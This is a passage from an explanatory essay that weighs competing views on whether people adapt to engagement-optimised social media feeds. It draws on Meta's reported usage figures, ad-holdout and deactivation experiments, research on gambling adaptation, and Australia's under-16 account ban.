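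The model gives each user two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current post, while system 2 looks ahead and knows what the user wants overall. If a post appeals to system 1, the user automatically moves on to the next one. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to open the app, taking into account that system 1 may keep the user there too long.

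Suppose, using invented numbers, that the time it takes to watch one video would be worth 1 point if spent away from the app. A video is worth 1.5 points while the user still wants to watch and nothing after that, so each wanted video gains the user half a point and each unwanted one loses them a full point. In the original feed, the user wants about ten videos, and each video has a 50% chance of pulling them straight into the next one. On average they watch one video too many.

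| Version of the feed | Wanted videos | Unwanted videos | Session length | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 1 | 11 | +4 |
| More worthwhile: the user wants more videos | 13 | 1 | 14 | +5.5 |
| Harder to leave: 80% chance of being pulled on | 10 | 4 | 14 | +1 |
| Harder still: 90% chance of being pulled on | 10 | 9 | 19 | −4 |

The second and third versions both lengthen the average session from 11 videos to 14, but one makes the user better off than before and the other makes them worse off. A test of session length would not distinguish them, so a company that tries many small changes and keeps whichever ones lengthen sessions could move towards either.

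In the fourth version, the user's system 2 recognises that a visit would do more harm than good, and the user stops opening the app. The company would see sessions get steadily longer until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users. It also limits the second view, because people who cannot resist a feed once they open it may still be able to stay away.

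The model is theoretical and does not measure how much of anyone's viewing is unwanted. The 31% estimate measures something close to that, and comes from an experiment that gave people a way to act on their plans. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that companies could use small amounts of additional data to tell the two kinds of content apart.

### Time spent on Meta's apps

Many people have used Facebook for more than fifteen years. If their attention were becoming much harder to hold, we might expect them to spend less time there, but Meta's executives report that time spent is rising. The table lists the main figures they gave investors. The figures for the second quarter of 2025 come from Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*, a third-party source, and the rest come from Meta's own transcripts.

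| Quarter | What Meta's executives reported |
|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | Better recommendations raised time spent by 5% on Facebook and 6% on Instagram in that quarter alone |
| July–September 2025 | Better recommendations led to 5% more time on Facebook and 10% more on Threads, Meta's text-based app |
| July–September 2025 | Time spent watching video on Instagram was up more than 30% on the previous year, and total time on Facebook and Instagram in the United States grew by at least 10% |
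| April–June 2026 | Time on Instagram worldwide grew by at least 10% in a year, largely because of better recommendations |
| April–June 2026 | Time spent watching video on Facebook grew 9% worldwide, and by over 10% in the United States and Canada |

Meta's audience has kept growing since then. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta adds users and revenue as AI costs climb*, reports that 3.64 billion people a day used at least one of Meta's apps in the third quarter of 2026, 40 million more than in the previous quarter. The number of ads shown rose by 10% over the year, compared with 14% in the second quarter. But Meta can change how many ads it shows per hour, so that slowdown does not show whether people are spending less time on its apps.

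These figures fit the second view, but they come from executives who want investors to believe the company is growing and who choose which numbers to present. In the July 2026 call, for example, Li gave the growth in video time on Facebook but not in total time. Video time can rise quickly when a company replaces photos and text with video, even if people spend no more time on the app.

Total time also depends on how many people use the apps. If the number of Instagram users grew by 5% and each user spent 5% more time on the app, total time would grow by just over 10%. New users would account for about half of that increase, and their time on the app would not show how long-time users respond.

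If Meta used short tests to measure the gains it credits to recommendations, those gains could also shrink in the long run, because short tests miss what users learn later.

Individual improvements can also be small. Li described the largest single improvement to the ranking of Reels so far, which draws on more of each user's history. It raised the number of Instagram sessions by 0.15%, with particularly strong gains in time spent and sharing. It would take about 64 improvements of that size to raise sessions by 10%, so growth of this kind depends on a company finding many small gains year after year.

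Zuckerberg said in October 2025 that the room for improvement "shows no sign of being near the end". He added that Meta was short of computing power for its existing apps and could profitably use more. In July 2026, Li said that Meta was training a large model on recommendation data and had seen "healthy scaling laws", meaning that performance improved predictably as the company used more data and computing power. Both had reasons to sound optimistic, since they were justifying very large investments. But if they are right, feeds could improve faster in the next few years than they have in the past.

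### The race between tiring and improving

A simple formula shows how the two processes combine:

pull next year = pull this year × (1 − h) × (1 + g)

Here pull means the time a person spends on the feed on an average day. Each year people become less responsive by a fraction h, say 10%, and the company improves the feed by a fraction g.

| Yearly improvement (g) | Yearly change in pull | Pull after ten years, starting from 60 minutes |
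|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 × 1.05 = 0.945, a fall of 5.5% | 34 minutes |
| 11.1% | 0.90 × 1.111 = 1.00, no change | 60 minutes |
| 15% | 0.90 × 1.15 = 1.035, a rise of 3.5% | 85 minutes |

People adapt equally fast in all three rows, but in the last one they end up spending more time on the feed than they did at the start.

People can be adapting whether use is rising or flat, so researchers cannot work out h from total time alone. Use would rise by 3.5% a year if people did not adapt at all and the feed improved by 3.5%, but also if people became 30% less responsive and the feed improved by 48%. Meta's figures are ambiguous in the same way. To separate h from g, researchers need to measure one of them independently. Viewing logs from the same people over several years can help, but the feed also changes during those years.

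In Google's results, users' willingness to click on ads fell and then levelled off, which suggests that people don't keep adapting at the same rate forever, although the formula assumes they do. If adaptation has a limit, even a slowly improving feed eventually outweighs it. For example, if people become 20% less responsive to a feed and then stop adapting, while the company improves it by 3% a year, then after eight years the feed holds them for longer than it did at the start, because 0.8 × 1.03⁸ is about 1.01.

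Improvement may have a limit as well. People need to sleep and work, so an app that already takes up two hours of someone's day has less time left to gain. Each improvement may also be harder to find than the last. The second view can still be right if feeds have not reached this limit yet, and growth in time spent suggests that Meta's have not, at least for its users as a whole.

### Whether more time means more satisfaction

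Critics of the second view can reply that people spend more time on feeds because feeds have become better. On this account, the improvement g benefits users, and users are not in a contest with the feed.

Li, a Meta executive, described time spent and sharing as strong signs that the company is matching people with content that suits them. She also said Instagram users can now write instructions for their recommendations in ordinary language, and that over 80% of people who engage with a similar tool on Facebook keep using it. The 80% covers only people who decided to try the tool, so it doesn't show how many people choose their own recommendations. If many did and then watched more, that would be good evidence of satisfaction.

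In a 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues distinguish addictive features, which people would choose in advance not to have, from features that are simply engaging, which make people want to allow themselves more time. Both increase time spent, but only the engaging features make people better off. Allcott and colleagues say researchers need to do more work to tell the two apart.

They also estimate that overuse costs American users about $20 billion a year, while each large platform gives them between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value beyond what they pay. Someone can therefore use an app more than they want to and still be much better off than without it.

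This weakens the claim that feeds harm people overall, but the second view does not depend on that claim. It concerns the extra time people spend as feeds improve, which may be worth much less to them than their use as a whole. In the 2020 experiment, people gave up 39% of their time on the apps for $2.50 an hour, so they valued much of that time at less than that. Users gain little if better ranking mostly adds minutes of this kind, but they may gain a lot if it also makes the rest of their viewing more enjoyable, and growth in time spent would look the same in both cases.

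## The view that there is little capture to resist

People who hold the third view think most users spend about as much time on feeds as they want to, or have fallen into an ordinary habit. They see no more reason to ask how people resist Instagram than to ask how people resist novels or the radio, because they think nobody has demonstrated the harm that the question assumes.

### Earlier alarms about new media

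In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported on hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in the cinema. She compared them to chronic alcoholics. Americans owned 1.5 million radio sets in 1923 and 44 million by 1940.

In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, the psychologist Amy Orben (2020) compares Preston's article with today's worries about social media. She remarks that many parents would now be delighted if their children put down their phones and listened to a radio drama. She describes a cycle with four stages. A new technology spreads and people begin to worry, usually about children. Politicians take up the worry and ask scientists to resolve it. The scientists have no shared theory to build on, so they start again with the broad questions that others asked about the previous technology.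 Before they reach useful answers, a newer technology arrives and people begin to worry about that instead.

Orben's history is a good reason to distrust alarm on its own, but it does not show that feeds are harmless. By her account, a panic usually ends because a newer technology arrives, whether or not researchers have settled the question. So the end of the panic over radio doesn't prove that radio did children no harm. Unlike a feed, a radio station also broadcast the same drama to every child and could not learn what kept a particular one listening.

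Why people worry about a technology is also a separate question from whether they are right to worry. In *What I Didn't Grow Up With Is Dangerous*, Protzko and Schooler study how people's own experience shapes which technologies they think endanger young people, and explicitly make no claim about whether those technologies do harm.

### The dispute over the word "addiction"

According to Nautilus' *You May Not Need to Slow Your Scroll*, the US Surgeon General warned in early 2023 that excessive use of social media can affect the brain in ways similar to substance abuse. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. A judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, as Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports, and Meta appealed in July. Techdirt's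 *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that experts have repeatedly rejected the science behind such verdicts.

Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood, who wrote the 2020 review of habit research, have since tested how well the word "addiction" fits Instagram use. Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025), a press release from the study's publisher, gives the main results. They surveyed a roughly representative sample of 380 American adults who used Instagram, with an average age of 44. They asked how addicted people felt and checked for symptoms of addiction, which typically include cravings, withdrawal, difficulty controlling use and carrying on despite harm.

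Of these users, 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, and 5% agreed substantially, but only 2% had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction. Anderson and Wood suspect that the news media contribute to this gap. They found 4,383 American news articles from November 2021 to November 2024 that used the phrase "social media addiction", and 50 that used "social media habit".

In a second sample of 824 adult Instagram users, the researchers prompted some people to think of their use as an addiction. Those people felt less in control of their use and blamed both themselves and Instagram more for overuse. If this result holds up, the label could weaken people's efforts to cut down.

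The 2% figure is imprecise because it represents only about eight of 380 people. The study also covered adults, while the Los Angeles case concerned someone who began using the platforms as a child. Counting articles shows how journalists write, but not whether their wording changed what readers believe about themselves.

Even if the figure is accurate, capture could be common without many people being addicted. A man who means to watch for ten minutes every evening and stays for forty may have no cravings, withdrawal or serious harm. Allcott and colleagues attributed 31% of app use to self-control problems, an estimate that does not depend on anyone being clinically addicted, and Anderson and Wood argued in their own review that habits can persist against a user's wishes. The sceptics therefore need evidence that people value the time they spend on feeds.

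### Nine years of Facebook without ads

The largest experiment they can cite concerns advertising. Since 2013, Facebook has shown almost no ads to a random 0.5% of its users. The company assigns people to this holdout group when they open an account, so they have seen hardly any ads for as long as they have been members. They do not know they are in the group.

*The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) used the ad-free group to measure how much worse off ads make users. In March and April 2022 the researchers surveyed 53,166 people in 13 countries, including 13,449 from that group. The journal version (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) has a sample of 53,083 and reaches the same conclusion.

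Each person received one take-it-or-leave-it offer of a random sum, from $5 to $100 or the local equivalent, to stop using Facebook for a month. Participants knew that the researchers might hold them to their answers, which gave them a reason to be honest. Facebook held 381 of them to their answers. Of these, 170 had chosen the money, and 113 stayed off Facebook and collected it.

The researchers used the share of people who accepted each sum to estimate the median willingness to accept, the payment at which half of users would agree to leave Facebook for a month. If ads made Facebook much worse, people who saw them would agree to leave for less money.

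| Users | Median without ads | Median with ads | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $31.95 | $31.04 | −$0.90 (−3.06 to 1.25) |
| Newest third of members | $23.92 | $21.64 | −$2.29 (−5.25 to 0.68) |
| Middle third | $32.78 | $30.71 | −$2.08 (−6.16 to 2.01) |
| Longest-standing third | $44.65 | $46.29 | +$1.64 (−4.04 to 7.31) |

The overall gap of 90 cents could easily be due to chance. The sample was large enough that the researchers would probably have detected a gap of $3.18, about a tenth of what people thought Facebook was worth. The result for the United States alone is less certain. The medians there were $52.90 without ads and $48.53 with them, and the data are compatible with ads not reducing Facebook's value to users at all or reducing it by as much as $12.82 a month.

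In the week before the survey, people with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than people without them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that ads draw users away to other sites. Yet the ad-free users did not value Facebook measurably more. A sceptic can say that this is because ads do little damage, but the ad-free users also spent more time on Facebook. Unless useful ads made up the difference for everyone else, those extra minutes were worth very little, as the second view would predict.

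The longest-standing members asked for roughly twice as much as the newest. A sceptic would say Facebook becomes more useful as people collect friends, groups and photographs there. Someone who believes in capture would say the habit has deepened, although the habits Allcott and colleagues measured level off within months. The pattern could also arise without anyone's valuation changing, if people who cared little for Facebook had quit before the survey. Country may also contribute, because the ad-free median was $14.95 in Mexico and $52.90 in the United States, where Facebook caught on early. A survey taken at one moment cannot separate these explanations.

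If people learn to tune out ads, the harm from ads should shrink with experience. The differences in the table move in that direction, from −$2.29 among the newest members to +$1.64 among the oldest, but all three intervals include zero, so this may be noise.

Four of the advertising study's seven authors worked for Meta when the paper came out, and a fifth had done so during the research. The other two had received unrestricted gifts from the company. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, warn that technology companies can choose which findings to publish. They add that Meta researchers accepted a looser statistical standard when studying Facebook's benefits to well-being than Meta and academics used when jointly studying possible effects on the 2020 US election. The advertising study's large sample and real payments left less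 room for a slanted design, but it is harder to know whether Meta would have released the paper if it had found that users hated ads.

### Hiding the ads in the browser

Researchers independent of Meta have reached a similar result. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, recruited 1,810 American Facebook users, who installed a browser extension that recorded what they saw. After six weeks, the extension began hiding ads for 413 users and left the feed unchanged for a comparison group of 414. The rest took part in a separate test of ad targeting.

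The extension hid 82% of the ads, which had made up about 13% of the posts and comments people saw. Over the next six weeks, users whose ads were hidden spent 6% more time on Facebook than the comparison group and looked at 9% more posts and comments. Cutting the number of ads by 1% therefore raised time by about 0.07% (6 ÷ 82). The 6% increase was about 40 seconds a day and was not statistically significant in the analysis the researchers had planned in advance. Two other analyses, which reduced the influence of a few very heavy users, found a clearer increase of about 1.6 minutes a day over 19 weeks. Hiding the ads did not measurably change how much money people wanted to give up Facebook.

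This sample probably tolerated ads better than most people do. The researchers recruited through Facebook ads, which excluded people who blocked ads there or wouldn't click on one. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, and many people mainly use Facebook on their phones. The nine-year experiment has neither problem, but it surveyed only people who were still using Facebook, so it missed anyone the ads had driven away.

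Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods*, also find that people's use of Facebook and Instagram responds little to the number of ads. This support is only partly independent, because one of their two experiments is the nine-year experiment.

Listeners to Pandora, an American internet radio service, reacted more strongly. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) assigned almost 35 million people to one of nine levels of advertising for 21 months, with more than twice as many ads at the highest level as at the lowest. People who heard more ads listened fewer hours and fewer days, and were more likely to stop listening altogether or to pay for the ad-free version. The long-run response was three times as large as a one-month experiment would have shown. This supports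 one part of the sceptics' case, that people can gradually notice that a free service has become worse and use it less.

### What indifference to ads can show

Facebook users may put up with ads because they find them only slightly annoying, find some of them useful, or have learned to skip them, as Google's search users partly did.

The test of targeting helps choose between these explanations. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues replaced some of the ads shown to 538 users with ads that Facebook had targeted at other people, keeping the number of ads the same. Use of Facebook did not change significantly in the first six weeks, but over 19 weeks, time on Facebook and the number of posts and comments viewed each fell by 13%. If users had been ignoring ads completely, it would not have mattered which ones they saw. Well-chosen ads apparently have some value to users, who took weeks to notice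 the loss.

Facebook's ads probably bother people little partly because they are easy to skip. A user can scroll past one in a second, while a Pandora listener has to sit through an ad that interrupts the music. The two services differ in many other ways, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The second view can explain this indifference equally well. Economists often treat ads as the price of a free service, and people with a strong habit tend to keep consuming when the price goes up, as many smokers do when cigarettes become more expensive. So captured users would keep scrolling when Facebook showed them more ads, just as satisfied users would.

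None of these experiments changed the feed's ordinary posts or how Facebook ranked them. To test the feed the way it has tested ads, Facebook would have to keep a random group of users on a chronological feed from the day they joined.

### What a price leaves out

Sceptics also argue that the payments people demand to give up Facebook show how much it benefits them. But a heavy smoker might demand a large sum to go a month without cigarettes, partly because of the craving, and few people would take that sum as a measure of how much smoking improves the smoker's life. The payment shows how badly people want to keep something, which may differ from how much it benefits them. Researchers who pay people to leave Facebook for a few weeks report small improvements in mood, even though those people wanted money to leave.

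The price people ask to leave a platform also depends on what everyone else does. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues use data from an Instagram experiment in which people valued the platform more when more others used it. Someone may ask for $50 to leave if their friends are staying, but far less if their friends are leaving too.

Sceptics can reply that people who allege harm should have to prove it, and that most experiments have found only small effects. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, answer with the example of Duolingo, a language-learning app. If long-time users stopped for a week, they would speak the language almost as well as before, but this would not show that years of lessons had taught them nothing. Similarly, a few weeks away from a feed may not undo the effects of years of use, so a small effect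 from a short break does not show that the long exposure had a small effect. This argument leaves open the possibility of harm but is not evidence of it.

Orben's history of panics supports the sceptics' case. But the University of Cambridge reports that she and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University have since accused technology companies of using the lack of hard evidence to resist regulation, while withholding the data that researchers would need to produce that evidence. They propose that when a company obstructs independent research, policymakers should require less evidence of harm before testing remedies.

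## The view that societies adapt where individuals do not

People who hold the fourth view doubt that years of scrolling make anyone much better at resisting feeds. They expect communities to protect people by changing their rules and norms. A fifteen-year-old in 2035 might find a feed as absorbing as a fifteen-year-old did in 2015 but spend less time on it, because her school locks phones away, her friends meet without them and the apps she can legally use no longer play the next video automatically.

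Optimised feeds are too recent to show whether societies adapt to them over several decades. Gambling has a longer record. Many countries expanded it rapidly from the late 1980s, and researchers have been counting problem gamblers since.

### Exposure and adaptation in gambling

Problem gambling is gambling that damages someone's finances, health or relationships. Surveys usually measure it by counting the people who score above a threshold on a questionnaire. The exposure hypothesis, also called the access hypothesis, is the idea that problem gambling becomes more common as gambling becomes easier to access. The American psychologist Howard Shaffer and his colleagues divided exposure, much as a toxicologist would, into dose (how much gambling is available), potency (how harmful that type of gambling is) and duration (how many years people have lived with it).

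When Shaffer's group compared this model with survey data, they concluded that populations also adapt. Their adaptation hypothesis holds that problem gambling rises when a new form of gambling arrives, then levels off or falls even if that form remains available. Shaffer and his colleague Debi LaPlante suggested that this happens because the novelty fades, people learn from one another and from the damage they see, and governments and charities develop prevention and treatment.

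Zoglauer, Czernecka and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship Between Physical Availability of Gambling and Gambling Behaviour*, reviewed 27 studies and gave more weight to the better ones. About two-thirds of the weighted evidence on problem gambling supported the exposure hypothesis. All of the weighted evidence on adaptation supported the adaptation hypothesis, but only four studies could test it, because it takes at least three measurements of a population to tell a steady rise from one that is levelling off.

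One of the four studies followed residents of Hull, in Quebec, from before a casino opened there until four years after, with people in Quebec City as a comparison. A year after the opening, Hull residents were gambling more often. By the second and fourth years they were gambling less again, and problem gambling had not risen. However, only 203 of the original 810 Hull residents were still taking part in the fourth year, and people who had developed gambling problems may have been among the most likely to drop out. Hull residents were also more likely than people in Quebec City to say they knew someone who might be a problem gambler.

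### More machines, more years

The best-known estimate of both effects comes from a 2009 meta-analysis of 34 surveys in Australia and New Zealand, where pubs and clubs installed large numbers of electronic gambling machines. Stubbs and Storer (2009), who did the analysis with Max Abbott, summarise it in their *Gambling Inquiry Submission* to Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body. Each extra machine in an area was associated with about 0.8 more problem gamblers. If the number of machines per person stayed the same, the share of adults with a gambling problem fell by about 0.09 percentage points a year, or about one point every eleven years.

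In a town of 100,000 adults, 0.09 points is 90 people, so:

yearly change in problem gamblers = 0.8 × machines added − 90

If the town adds no machines, it has 90 fewer problem gamblers after a year. If it adds about 112, the two effects cancel out. If it adds 250, it has 110 more problem gamblers, even though people adapt just as fast. New South Wales had about 2,500 machines per 100,000 people, so an increase of roughly 4.5% a year would have been enough to hide the adaptation there. A feed that improves each year can hide its users' adaptation in the same way.

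The effect of adding machines showed no clear sign of levelling off. The estimated levelling-off point was four times the machine density in New South Wales, and that estimate could easily have been due to chance. If people in these surveys adapted at all, they seem to have done so as time passed, not because there were many machines.

### Did people learn, or did governments regulate?

Stubbs and Storer thought the yearly decline could be due to harm-reduction measures, but could equally reflect how hard it is to pay for a gambling problem for many years. They also calculated that a survey would need about 26,000 people to detect a 10% change in problem gambling, far more than most surveys include.

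*Cross Validation of the Gambling Problem Severity Subscale*, a study of Ontario high-school students, lists explanations that the Canadian researcher Robert Williams and his colleagues proposed for a similar fall in Canada. People may have become more aware of the harm, lost interest as the novelty wore off, or benefited from better prevention and treatment. But severe problem gamblers may also have dropped out of the surveyed population through bankruptcy or suicide. In that case, the figures would improve because the people most harmed were no longer counted, much as average use of an app can change when its heaviest users quit.

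New Zealand helps separate learning from regulation because its main restrictions came late. Pubs and clubs began installing gambling machines in 1988. In the national surveys, the share of adults who had ever had a severe gambling problem fell from 2.7% in 1990 to 1.0% in 1999, while casinos opened and spending on gambling doubled. Parliament limited machines and banned new casinos only in 2003, so those restrictions cannot explain the fall.

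Changing attitudes may explain some of the improvement. The share of New Zealanders who strongly agreed that heavy gambling was a growing problem rose from about one in five in 1985 to about half in 2005. Weekly play of fast, repetitive games such as gambling machines and scratch cards fell from 18% of adults in 1990 to 10% in 1999 and 6% in 2012. But the 1990s figures probably exaggerate the improvement. The share of people who said they had ever had a problem fell by more than half in nine years. Since a past problem cannot be undone, this suggests that some people forgot or did not admit to theirs. Problems in the previous six months also fell, which is better evidence of real change.

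After the 2003 law, the number of machines in pubs and clubs dropped from 25,221 to 17,534 in eight years, but problem gambling did not measurably fall between 1999 and 2012. The law may have prevented a rise, but there is no way to tell from these surveys. Researchers followed a group of adults from 2012 to 2013. The number of problem gamblers stayed about the same, but about half were different people, and around half of the new cases had reported problems earlier in life. This supports the claim that some individuals remain susceptible even when their society gambles less.

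A later study casts doubt on the yearly decline itself. *A meta-regression analysis of 41 Australian problem gambling prevalence estimates* (Markham, Young and colleagues, 2017) covered surveys of more than 267,000 people. Problem gambling was about 1.3 times as common when people in a state lost an extra 1% of household income to machines and casinos. This supports the exposure hypothesis, although the plausible range ran from barely any difference to 1.7 times.

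The decline over the years appeared in only one of Markham and colleagues' three models. Australian surveys used one questionnaire up to 2000 and a different one from 2003, and the older one classed more people as problem gamblers. Markham and colleagues first assumed, from earlier comparisons, that the older questionnaire found 1.6 times as many. On that assumption, problem gambling fell by about 4% a year. When they let the data influence the figure, it rose to more than twice as many, and the decline disappeared. The 2009 meta-analysis also had to convert scores between questionnaires, so its decline may depend partly on the conversion.

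Even after adjusting for such differences, Markham and colleagues found so much unexplained variation that they questioned whether anyone should compare these surveys at all. *Gambling consumption and harm*, a systematic review, reports that many studies also record only whether people gamble, a poor measure of how much they gamble.

Gambling therefore offers limited support for the fourth view. The evidence for harm from exposure is stronger than the evidence for adaptation, and where adaptation did occur, changing habits and attitudes may have mattered more than law. Gambling is also only loosely comparable to feeds. A government can count and cap gambling machines, but a company can make a feed more potent by changing its ranking weights without anyone outside seeing the change. Zoglauer and colleagues left online gambling, the kind that most resembles a feed, out of their review partly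 because people can reach it anywhere at any time, which leaves no objective way to measure its availability.

### Why people stay on apps they would rather not have

The comparison with gambling leaves out the fact that people often join social media because their friends have. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) describe a situation in which many users would prefer that nobody used a platform, but each is worse off leaving alone while everyone else stays. They tested the idea in 2023 with more than 1,000 students from various American colleges, and the final version of the paper appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2025.

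The researchers asked students who used TikTok or Instagram to make a series of choices that revealed the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. A randomly drawn price then determined whether the deal could go ahead. Students could not change this price with their answers, so they had nothing to gain by exaggerating.

Students put a price on three situations. In the first, the student would be the only one to leave. For the other two, the researchers said they would run a large deactivation at the student's university if they could recruit two-thirds of the students there.

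| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student leaves and everyone else stays | Asks for $55 | Asks for $47 |
| The student leaves after the researchers have asked all other participating students to leave for money | Asks for $39 | Asks for $37 |
| All participating students, including this one, leave together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

These are averages. For TikTok, 60% of users would have paid for everyone to leave together, but for Instagram only 46% would have.

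The first and last rows differ because they compare the app with different alternatives. Let u(1, X) be what the app is worth to someone who uses it when a share X of other people do. Let u(0, X) be what it is like to go without the app while those others use it, and set life without the app for anyone at zero. Then, for a free app:

value of staying when others stay = u(1, X) − u(0, X)

value of the app existing at all = u(1, X)

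Most studies of social media's value, including those that pay people to leave Facebook, measure the first quantity. If being left out is unpleasant, u(0, X) is negative, and the first quantity overstates the second. The averages imply that u(0, X) for four weeks is −24 − 55 = −$79 for TikTok and −$53 for Instagram. The comparison is approximate, because the deactivation would have covered only students at one university.

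When Bursztyn and colleagues asked students why they still used the app, fear of missing out was the most common reason. To check that students did not just dislike technology or other people's phone habits, the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, whose non-users should feel less left out. Students valued map apps even if everyone would lose them together.

People who choose to join such a study may be keener than most to get off these apps. Only 57% of those who started the TikTok survey, and 46% for Instagram, agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Women were overrepresented. Students also put the chance of the mass deactivation of Instagram happening at only about 45%, so some may not have taken the offer seriously. But those who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on the platform's existence, so doubt probably led to an underestimate of the size of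 the trap.

The trap does not depend on habit or weak self-control. A student could recognise every trick in the feed and watch only what she meant to watch, yet still stay because her friends arrange their weekends there. Learning to resist the feed would not help her, but a rule or norm that moved her friends off the app at the same time would. The trap also gives companies a reason to make life harder for people who stay away, for instance by tying a popular messaging service to a social media platform.

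### Australia's minimum age

In December 2025, Australia became the first country to bar under-16s from holding accounts on major platforms, including TikTok, Instagram, Facebook, Snapchat, X and YouTube. The law requires companies to take reasonable steps to keep younger children off, and those that don't can be fined up to A$49.5 million (about US$35 million). In June 2026 the government announced plans to double the maximum fine.

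The first official figures appeared in July 2026, when the online safety regulator, eSafety, released data from a study that will run for two years. The News International's *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban* (2026) reports that the study surveyed more than 4,000 people. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reports that the share of under-16s with an account fell by about a fifth, from 52.4% in December to 42.1% in March. The share who used social media at all, with or without an account, fell by about a twentieth, from 85.9% to 81.5%. Most children who had accounts before the law still had them in March or had opened new ones, which eSafety blamed on weak age checks.

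Reuters' *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reports that account ownership fell most on YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok. These falls may matter more than the small fall in use suggests, since a platform has less data on someone who watches without an account and may be less able to tailor the feed to them. But some of the change may be seasonal, because Australia's summer holidays start in December and children are back at school by March. Children may also have become less willing to admit to having an account.

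A smaller study by the University of Newcastle in Australia tracked 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 from before the law until three months after it took effect. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms. Around two-thirds of participants had encountered an age check, most often a request to state their age or supply a photo. Between 15% and 19% used a fake account, between 9% and 29% used someone else's, and up to 11% used private browsing.

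Daily use stayed the same among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose among those over 16. The over-16s are a rough comparison group, because the law does not apply to them. If use would otherwise have risen among younger teenagers too, the law reduced it by more than the slight fall observed. But with 408 people across three age groups, these differences could be due to chance.

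### Design rules, lawsuits and limits that people set themselves

Age limits restrict who may hold an account, but European regulators have also targeted the feed itself. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their feeds that does not rely on profiling, the use of personal data to predict what someone will respond to. In February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the Act through addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The announcement did not in itself change the app, because TikTok can contest the finding before the Commission decides whether to impose a fine.

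A feed without profiling protects only people who switch to it. They have to find the setting and then keep choosing a feed that is probably less entertaining. If the profiled feed stays the default, the people who most need the alternative may be the least likely to use it. A ban on a design feature would reach everyone, but regulators would first have to show that the feature does harm, and a company could replace it with something similar.

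In the United States, courts have moved faster than Congress. The $6 million that a Los Angeles jury awarded one young woman is trivial for companies the size of Meta and Google. The verdict therefore protects other users only if it encourages enough similar claims to make the disputed designs expensive to keep. It also came years after she started using the platforms as a child.

People can limit their own use without waiting for a court or a parliament to act. In the 2020 experiment by Allcott and colleagues, most people who received a tool for limiting their apps kept using it. But they had volunteered for a study and the researchers gave them the tool, and far fewer people might set limits on their own. One person's use of the tool also does nothing about the collective trap, because her friends are still on the app.

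Schools can act on a whole group of friends at once, and many have restricted phones. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes school device bans and online safety rules as recent, and calls the research on how social media affects young people's academic results and skills ambiguous. It also cites evidence that time spent on social media has been falling in every age group since 2022. If that is right, the fall began about three years before Australia's law, so neither that law nor the countries following Australia can have started it.

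### Late rules and easy evasion

Critics of this view say that collective responses come too late. Instagram launched in 2010, and Australia's age limit took effect fifteen years later, when someone who had joined at thirteen in the first year was twenty-eight. New Zealand also took fifteen years to pass a law restricting gambling machines after the first ones appeared in pubs. Companies test changes to their feeds every week, so a rule written for one version may not cover the next.

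A defender can reply that norms often move before laws do, as they seem to have done in New Zealand, where people cut back on gambling machines years before Parliament acted. A late rule also protects children who have not yet joined a platform. A rule need not change every time a feed does if it targets something that stays the same, such as the age of the account holder. Other governments seem to agree, since Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye have moved towards similar legislation.

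Evasion is the more serious problem, because people can switch products as well as dodge checks. After Norway banned slot machines in 2007, surveys of secondary-school students found that weekly play on the machines fell but weekly gambling on other games rose. Something similar could happen in Australia. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports that nearly 22% of children were on Pinterest, which the law does not restrict. But their use of AI chatbots did not change significantly, so children do not seem to have replaced social media with those, at least in the first three months.

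The Australian government compares its social media ban to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). A drinking age doesn't stop every fifteen-year-old from drinking, but it makes alcohol harder to get and gives parents a rule they didn't make themselves. By that standard, a one-fifth fall in account ownership within three months is a reasonable start.

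The comparison is weaker if the collective trap is real. A teenager who obeys a drinking age benefits even when others break it, because her health does not depend much on what they drink. But a teenager who gives up Instagram while four-fifths of her age group stay on social media may just be left out. The students in the American experiment wanted $55 to quit TikTok by themselves but would have paid to quit together, so a law that gets only a few children to quit could make those few worse off. Norms and rules would have to get most of a friendship group to quit to free its members from the trap, and Australia's law fell far short of that in its first three months.

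## Does the pull weaken over years of use?

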